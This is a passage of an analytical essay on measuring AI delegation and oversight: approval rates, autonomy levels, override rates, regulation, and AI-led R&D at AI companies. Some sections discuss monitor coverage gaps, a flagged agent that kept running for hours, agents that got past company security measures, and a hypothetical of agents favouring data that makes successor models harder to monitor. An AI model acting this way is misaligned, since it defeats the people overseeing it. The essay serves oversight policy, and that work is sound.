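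### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code on a user's computer. At the start of 2026, it asked by default for approval before each action, which corresponds roughly to level 5 on the 2000 list. Users could instead let it approve its own actions and interrupt it if something looked wrong, which is closer to level 7.

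Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people moved between these arrangements. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions increased too, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

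If a manually approved session scores 4/9 and an automatic one 6/9, $D$ rises from 0.49 for new users to 0.53 for experienced ones. The increase in delegation is real, but $D$ does not measure the change in how people supervise. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users give up routine approval and interrupt more often, stepping in when the agent goes wrong.

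There are other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder work, which needs more correction. People who distrusted it may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, in which case the rise in automatic approval partly reflects who stayed. Interruptions also aren't always corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but they also did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%).

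The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more often than users interrupt it. This doesn't fit well anywhere on the ten-level list, because the agent judges when a person should decide, whereas at level 5 the computer must always ask and at level 7 it never has to. If the agent judges well, the user could control every important decision by answering a few questions. Otherwise, the user may never hear about an important decision.

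Anthropic has a less detailed view of the agents that other companies build on its models. It used Claude to examine 998,481 actions by these agents, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. This figure is an upper limit, because checks showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% on simple tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, which are presumably the hardest to check.

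Claude also rated each action from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. This resembles a $D$ based on how agents seem to behave rather than on their stated level. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons. That is sensible because nobody has defined the difference between a 3 and a 4.

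Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of its plans for a whole piece of work. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether, so an inspector who read only the default settings would have assigned those sessions the wrong level of automation.

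Users reject plans far more often than permission requests, so the overall rejection rate depends heavily on what counts as a decision. In a session with one plan and 50 permission requests, Anthropic's rates imply that the user would reject about 1.9 of the 51 proposals on average, or 3.7%. That pooled figure suggests rubber-stamping, even though the user would reject the plan, probably the only proposal that mattered much, four times in ten. Users may also reject plans more often simply because plans involve matters of taste, while a request to list the files in a folder does not.

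Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve without thinking. It acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

### Where developers would draw the line

Logs don't show what people would choose without a default. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 responses. After they removed incomplete, careless and empty responses, 448 people remained, whose comments covered 1,535 tasks.

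The researchers then placed each comment on a five-level scale, adapted from the one Endsley and Kiris used in their 1995 car-navigation experiment. Each comment's level was the most autonomy the developer would accept for that task.

| Level | Developer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Decides and acts | Has no role |
| L2 | Decides and acts | Suggests |
| L3 | Must approve the result | Does the work |
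| L4 | May veto | Decides and acts |
| L5 | Has no required role | Decides and acts |

The median was L3, and 74% of responses were at L3 or below. Another 10% were at L4 and 16% at L5, so developers willing to give up their sign-off were often willing to give up the veto too. The limit depended heavily on the task. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, the typical developer stopped at suggestions. Acceptance was highest for testing, code review and security checks, where many developers wanted AI as an extra safeguard.

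Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Those who identified strongly with a task were less willing to give up the final decision, while those who found the task demanding were more willing to give it up. The last finding is relevant to regulators because it suggests that people may hand over decisions when they are overloaded, regardless of what they would prefer when less busy.

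Three language models classified the answers by majority vote, following fixed rules. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 participants, and their kappa was 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the ratings of AutoGen applications. The higher agreement is encouraging for inspections, but the raters were matching short comments to a list of phrases, which an inspector watching officers approve loans does not have.

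Choudhuri and colleagues mainly used a statistical model that relies only on the order of the levels. When they treated the levels as evenly spaced, the main predictors pointed in the same direction. Assuming equal spacing did little harm here because they were asking which developers accept more autonomy. The assumption would matter more for a tax, which would depend on how much more autonomy developers accept.

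These answers describe what developers want at one company that strongly encourages AI use, and those with firm views were probably more likely to write something usable. The answers fit reasonably well with Anthropic's logs, where a minority of sessions run without any approval. But developers who want to sign off on the work don't necessarily read it first. A developer at L3 who approves 97 of 100 requests has the arrangement that most of the Microsoft developers accepted, and neither the survey nor the log shows whether the developer thought about any of those 97 requests before approving them.

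### Override rates and review times

The obvious supplement to a stated level is the *override rate*, the share of the machine's proposals or actions that people reject, change or reverse. The standard objection is that a low rate may only mean that the system is usually right. Let $e$ be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that officers catch, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that they overturn by mistake. The override rate is then

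$$o = e\,c + (1-e)\,f.$$

The log gives $o$, which leaves three unknowns. Three banks with 10,000 decisions each can all report 1%:

| | Errors by the software | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful officers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive officers | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Good software, officers who override at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |

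The third bank is what a regulator might get by setting a minimum override rate. Officers could meet the target without opening a file.

Anthropic's internal records lend the objection some support. Between August and December 2025, its staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. A 2026 trial by Anthropic, in which people mostly chose the option their AI agent favoured, can be read in the same two ways.

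A regulator can narrow the possibilities by estimating $e$ separately. Suppose a second team decides a random sample of applications without seeing the software's answers, and concludes that 20% of the software's decisions were wrong. If officers override only 1%, they catch at most 1/20 of the errors, because $c$ cannot exceed $o/e$. This works only if the second team judges errors accurately, which is hard to check for loans because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

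Planting known errors avoids this difficulty. In a test of this kind by Anthropic, paid testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An override isn't always an improvement. In July 2026, US investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). The override shows that a person took control, but an override rate would count it the same as one that prevented a crash.

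*Review time* is the time a person spends on each case. A very short review time is good evidence that nobody read the whole file, since eight seconds is enough for only 32 words at a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute. A long one proves much less, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. A short review can also be a real check, because an experienced officer may need only a few seconds to find the one figure that matters.

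Average review times can mislead. If an officer spends two seconds on each of 96 files and ten minutes on each of another four, the average is 26 seconds, which is not close to the time spent on any file. A regulator would need the whole distribution, or at least the share of approvals made too quickly for anyone to have reviewed the file.

Review time is also easy to manipulate. A bank could make every review last at least a minute by disabling the "approve" button for the first minute. The Tesla drivers passed their car's attention check in about three seconds, and after the first week they passed it half a second faster even though their attention had worsened.

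A more informative check is whether review time and override rates vary with the case. Officers who are actually deciding should take longer over a borderline application than an obvious one, and overturn the software more often where a later audit finds it was wrong. If they spend four seconds on every application, and their few overrides are no more common when the software is wrong than when it is right, their approval is probably a formality, whatever level of automation the bank has declared.

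## Levels in regulation and in AI companies' reports

Regulators have used levels for years, mostly to decide which rules apply to a product. The clearest examples are in transport, where US, British and European authorities all sort automated systems into groups, and none of them adds or averages the levels.

In 2021 the US regulator NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order divides the six SAE levels into three groups. Features at Levels 0 and 1 are exempt. At Level 2, companies must report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or an airbag inflates. From Level 3 up, they must report many minor crashes as well. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature therefore has the same reporting duty as a taxi with nobody at the wheel.

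The order covers any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a crash would count as manual if the system switched itself off a second before impact. NHTSA counts the crashes in each group, and J3016's levels support little arithmetic beyond counting.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines self-driving without using the SAE levels. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". To qualify as self-driving, it must also be able to do so safely and legally. The government decides whether to authorise the vehicle, whereas under J3016 the manufacturer assigns the level.

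The Act separates features that need a "user-in-charge", who can take over when the car asks, from features that don't. A user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while such a feature is engaged. A court has to decide whether a person was responsible for a particular stretch of driving, so an average over many journeys would not help.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most finely graded of the three schemes. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning describes six levels, with the lower ones based on the stages of a task and the higher ones on the person's authority.

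| EASA level | What the AI system does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps with decisions | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person available as a safeguard | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | None |

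The guidance sets detailed objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. The designer uses a table to find which objectives apply, based on the level and how serious a failure would be. The stakes can therefore affect the requirements without anyone multiplying a level by a weight. A regulator of bank lending could do the same, for example by requiring a second officer for large loans at level 6 or above.

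### Staying below the line

A regulatory threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If a feature needs a permit at Level 3 but not at Level 2, a company can avoid the cost of the permit by keeping a person responsible for supervising it, even if that person has little to do.

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that the cars were not "autonomous" under state law because an employee in each one had to monitor it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona and obtained a California permit the following year.

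California's permit rules cover testing at Levels 3 to 5 and require permit holders to report how often people take over from the system. In 2020 Tesla told the California DMV that its new feature for city streets, part of Full Self-Driving, was at Level 2, so the rules did not apply. Critics including Philip Koopman thought the feature was a prototype of a higher-level system, and J3016 would classify such a prototype by the level its manufacturer intended. The DMV initially accepted Tesla's classification, then wrote in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. Tesla may simply have described the feature accurately, since drivers did have to watch the road. But the classification also exempted Tesla from reporting, and a regulator challenging it would have had to establish what the company intended.

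The delegation quantity $D$ would make this less tempting at any single boundary. With evenly spaced SAE scores, moving a feature from Level 3 to Level 2 would lower its score from 0.6 to 0.4, so a company taxed on $D$ would save a third of the tax on that feature, whereas under a threshold at Level 3 the feature would escape the rule completely. But companies would then have a reason to dispute every boundary, while NHTSA only has to police two.

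### Five roles for the user of an agent

AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps, have no settled equivalent of J3016. The best-known proposal, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington, defines each level by the user's role. The right-hand column below applies these roles to an agent that books a business trip.

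| Level | User's role | The trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the trip and has the agent look up particular flights |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on the plan, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks about preferences such as an aisle seat |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything except steps that need permission, such as paying |
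| 5 | Observer | The agent books the trip, and the user can watch or switch it off |

Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions. Their scale works well as a measure of delegation because it grades what people let the agent do.

The user's role doesn't determine how often the agent consults the user or how much influence the user has. An approver might see one request per trip or fifty. A level 3 agent that asks good questions may leave the user with more influence than a level 2 agent whose plan the user never edits.

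They also propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would submit evidence about an agent to an independent body, which would certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, tools and environment, so giving a travel-booking agent access to the company's bank account could require a new one.

One way to set that maximum is to test how much help the agent needs. Suppose the certifying body requires success on 80% of test trips, and the agent manages 60% with an observer, 72% with an approver and 85% with a consultant. It would get a certificate for level 3, since it needs at least a consultant's involvement to pass. The 80% threshold is a judgment, and an agent that meets it could still be unsafe if it pays a fraudster on one of the failed trips.

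A certificate would also work as a threshold, because it would limit what an agent may do. A regulator who wanted to know how much people had delegated would still need records of the level at which they used the agent.

### Six levels for AI research

The closest thing to a published figure for how much work is delegated to AI concerns AI research and development (R&D). AI companies increasingly use AI agents for their own R&D, and some people want to know how close this is to *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help.

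The levels come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET, the US occupational database, is too coarse to describe AI R&D. One of its tasks for computer scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore listed more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories. The category for running things, for instance, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping a public service online.

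They rated each task from 0 to 5, and later reports call these levels AL0 to AL5. The example in the last column, about a training run that has slowed down, is invented.

| Level | Name | Division of work | The slow training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy but doesn't change how the work is done | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
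| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts, while a human drives and reviews everything | AI searches the logs, and the engineer makes the diagnosis |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a human makes the calls | AI runs the tests the engineer chooses and drafts a repair |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a human supervises and approves | AI finds and repairs the fault, and the engineer approves the result |
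| AL5 | Autonomous | AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement | AI notices the slowdown and fixes it |

The upper levels depend on who directs and approves the work, but the lower ones also depend on how useful the AI is. If a better model makes an engineer's log searches much faster, the task may rise from AL1 to AL2 even though the engineer makes the same decisions as before. The rubric also has no separate level for a veto. A repair that takes effect unless the engineer objects within an hour could be AL4, because someone supervises it, or AL5, because that person may do very little.

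Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites corrections. It splits a task into several if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. This is sensible for forecasting, but it affects any percentage that counts tasks equally. If AI leads 10 of 60 tasks, its share is 17%. Splitting one of those ten into five parts, all led by AI, raises the share to 14 of 64, or 22%.

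A list based on current human work may also go out of date. Researchers write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI agents might not need to. Some tasks on the list could therefore disappear as a company delegates more of its research.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September 2026, Anthropic applied this scale to itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much R&D AI performs, how well people and software oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

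Anthropic found that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured subset. These are cumulative shares, so calculating them did not require deciding how far AL3 is from AL4.

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

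This is much better than relying on a few managers' guesses, because it covers many more tasks than Epoch AI's list and draws on records of actual work. But AI agents log nearly everything they do, while researchers who decide in conversation to drop a project may leave no record of it, so a sample drawn from records could overstate how much of the work AI leads.

The choice of rater also matters. Two Claude models disagreed widely about how much work to count as partly delegated in the Agent Delegability Index, and a similar disagreement about the line between AL3 and AL4 could change Anthropic's 26% figure substantially. Anthropic also makes the model that rates its work, which is a good reason for outsiders to rate a sample independently.

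A share of "work" also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 tasks. If those take an hour each and the other 74 take four hours each, AI leads 8% of the hours. If the lengths are swapped, it leads 58%. The result also depends on whether the hours are an agent's or a person's, because an agent might finish in ten minutes what would take a person a day.

### Turning the shares into $D$

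Anthropic did not publish an average, but its shares narrow down what the average could be. With scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the six levels, each cumulative share contributes one fifth of its value:

$$D = 0.2\,[F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + F(4) + F(5)]$$

$F(5)$ is 0 and $F(4)$ is 0.26. $F(1)$, $F(2)$ and $F(3)$ are each between 0.90 and 1, because work at AL3 or above also counts as work at AL1 or above and at AL2 or above. $D$ is therefore between 0.59 and 0.65.

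A regulator who thinks that people who direct AI closely have delegated little might instead score the levels 0, 0.02, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The same shares would then give a $D$ between 0.26 and 0.28. Anthropic would be well above or well below a cap of 0.4 depending on the scores chosen, which the definitions of the levels don't determine.

The share of work that AI leads has risen at least 26-fold since February. If that work was all at AL3 before and nothing else changed, $D$ would have risen by only about 0.05 with evenly spaced scores. A share at a threshold changes sharply when a lot of work crosses that threshold, but not at all when work changes level without crossing it. A regulator who tracked only the AL4 share would have seen almost no change up to February, even if a lot of work had been moving from AL2 to AL3.

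### Who checks the figures

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor measurements such as these and have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The company also expects the measurements to change if AI developers agree to slow down, as its chief executive has urged.

An early outside assessment shows how difficult publication can be. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, but a tax or cap based on such figures would need evidence that outsiders could use in a dispute.

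Another difference is that METR measured the pace of improvement rather than the degree of delegation. It concluded that Anthropic's internal AI was probably helping the company improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Delegation doesn't necessarily speed up research, because a company could let AI lead half of its work and get slower if people then spent their time repairing the results.

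### A line of research that the total hides

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, objects to reporting only company-wide shares. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may, on average, remain slightly involved in most work while AI leads every task in one line of research.

Suppose two companies each have four lines of research, with 25 equally weighted tasks in each.

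| Line of research | AI-led tasks at company P | AI-led tasks at company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 6 | 25 |
| Making models run faster | 7 | 1 |
| Testing models | 7 | 0 |
| Safety research | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 26 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Both companies report 26%. If all their other tasks are at AL3, they also have the same cumulative shares and the same $D$ under any scoring. But at company Q, AI leads all the preparation of training data. If the agents there started favouring data that made the next model harder to monitor, nobody working directly on the data would be in a good position to notice.

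Pistillo and colleagues would have companies report the levels for each category of task, with a flag for any line of research in which every task is at AL4 or above. The flag is important because task categories tend to describe kinds of work, such as writing code or monitoring runs, that recur in every line of research. If each of the four lines had the same 25 kinds of task, company Q could report, for nearly every kind, that AI led it in just one line out of four, and only the flag would show that it was the same line each time.

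But the flag also has a threshold, which a company could avoid crossing by keeping one minor task at AL3 or by defining each "line of research" to include something people still do. A regulator could instead flag lines where AI leads more than, say, 90% of the work, but would then need weights again.

The flag doesn't prove that people have lost control either, since a person still approves outputs at AL4. Pistillo and colleagues sometimes read too much into the level. In their summary, they take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. But later they describe decision-making as the least advanced kind of delegation, and report that people still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. The 26% figure can't show who makes these decisions, because AI could lead thousands of coding tasks without deciding whether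 to release a model.

The argument for why companies would want to go further is more convincing. It is based on an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session, doubling the agent's speed would save 10 minutes, while halving the wait would save 40. As agents get faster, human approval takes up more of the remaining time, so the pressure to move from AL4 to AL5 grows.

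### Testing the reviewers

Whether AL4 involves real supervision depends on the people who give approval. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting errors and measuring how many get through. For example, testers might add a backdoor to some code and see whether the AI monitors or the human reviewers find it. They would also plant bad proposals among the decisions a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model, and report how many the people reject.

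Other industries already test their staff on cases with known answers. US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to check whether staff see them, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples whose results the examiners already know. AI companies have let Apollo test their automated monitors in a similar way, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

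Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about one or two in every thousand, and those reviewers read about 50 of them, the ones the software ranks as most urgent. That implies a total of roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. If the ranking were no better than chance, a flagged transcript would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person.

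The wording of the test therefore matters. Suppose testers plant 200 flaws. The monitors flag 150 of them, human reviewers open 30 of the flagged cases and recognise 24, and engineers happen to notice 6 of the 50 that the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues define the miss rate as the share of flaws that neither monitors nor people identify, which is 44 out of 200, or 22%. But people recognised only 30 of the 200 flaws, so 85% escaped human notice. A regulator who cares about human control would want both figures.

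Their other measure, the time from an agent's action to a human remedy, covers part of this gap. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to finish. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether they could work fast enough.

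Tests with planted errors probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people who suspect a test pay more attention. The planted errors may also be easier to find than anything a capable agent would try to hide. Apollo has some interest in the proposal, since it runs tests of this kind. Still, the percentage of planted errors caught is easier to interpret than a level, because it has a true zero.

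### Hours, money and success rates

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics instead of a scale of levels. Some measure how much of the research AI does, and others measure how this automation affects progress and oversight. The paper doesn't combine the metrics, because none of them tracks automation perfectly and each can make up for weaknesses in others.

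Several measures have natural units. Companies could report how researchers spend their hours, how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and what share of R&D spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to staff. Anyone can average hours or money without first assigning scores.

But these units measure delegation only indirectly. Suppose a company spends $900 million on computing and $300 million on researchers, so capital's share of the spending is 75%. If the price of computing halves and the company buys the same amount, the share falls to 60%, even though people and machines are doing the same work as before.

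Two of the metrics, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and a list of what AI systems have permission to do, come closer to measuring delegation. Chan and colleagues consider both fairly easy for companies to start tracking. A permission list would show, for example, whether an agent may start a large training run without asking. It would not show how often the agent does so, but a company could not easily disguise the permissions by redefining a task.

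They also define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. AI could narrow the gap by freeing researchers to check more work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. Two companies with the same $D$ could have very different gaps. If AI use in important decisions and the number of defects that escape review both rise, that is more worrying than either change alone.

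For governments, they recommend confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, which Anthropic's redactions suggest is a real concern. But industry-wide totals would hide even more than the company-wide shares that Apollo criticises, because a fully AI-led line of research at one company would be combined with the work of all the others. A regulator could collect the detailed figures confidentially and publish only totals, as statistical offices do with company accounts.

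According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI uses the same list of tasks but reports success rates instead of levels. Separate rates for each category of task show much more about where agents are useful than one company-wide percentage does.

A success rate covers only the tasks that people give to agents. Suppose two teams have 100 tasks each. One gives agents 10 tasks and they complete 8, while the other gives them 90 and they complete 45. The first team's agents have the higher success rate, 80% against 50%, but the second team's agents completed more than five times as many tasks. A success rate also doesn't show who chose the research question or whether anyone checked the result.

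Counting the agents' effort, by contrast, can overstate how much people have delegated. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, so agents would account for 85% of all workdays. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such ratios will soon mean little. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One project like that can make human hours a tiny share of the total, even if a person set its goal and made every important choice.

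### California's proposal

California may be the first government to make companies report these levels. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents got past companies' security measures. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend rules on matters such as independent verification, emergency shutdowns and incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

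According to Pistillo and colleagues, the California Government Operations Agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels. A legal duty would then replace voluntary disclosure, which each company can design to suit itself. The state would also have to prescribe the list of tasks, the weights and the rater to make the figures comparable. Otherwise two companies could report 26% and 40% for the same division of work.

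Beyond reporting, the recommendations would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). This is probably the closest any government has come to limiting how much of a company's work AI may do.

Newsroom America describes recursive self-improvement as an AI model designing its successor "without human input". Read literally, this is another all-or-nothing test, like "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. A company where one person approved the final design would not meet it, even if AI had led every task up to that point. The reported levels could support a limit that applies earlier, such as a ban on research lines in which every task is at AL4 or above, unless people catch a minimum share of planted errors. Such a rule would use levels as thresholds,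 so it would not require averaging them.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. According to Moses, Californian laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, and an earlier start requires a two-thirds vote or some other special route. A reporting duty passed in 2027 would therefore normally begin in January 2028. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the leading companies expect AI agents to be developing their successors without people in 2027 or 2028, so the first mandatory report could come after the change it was meant to track.
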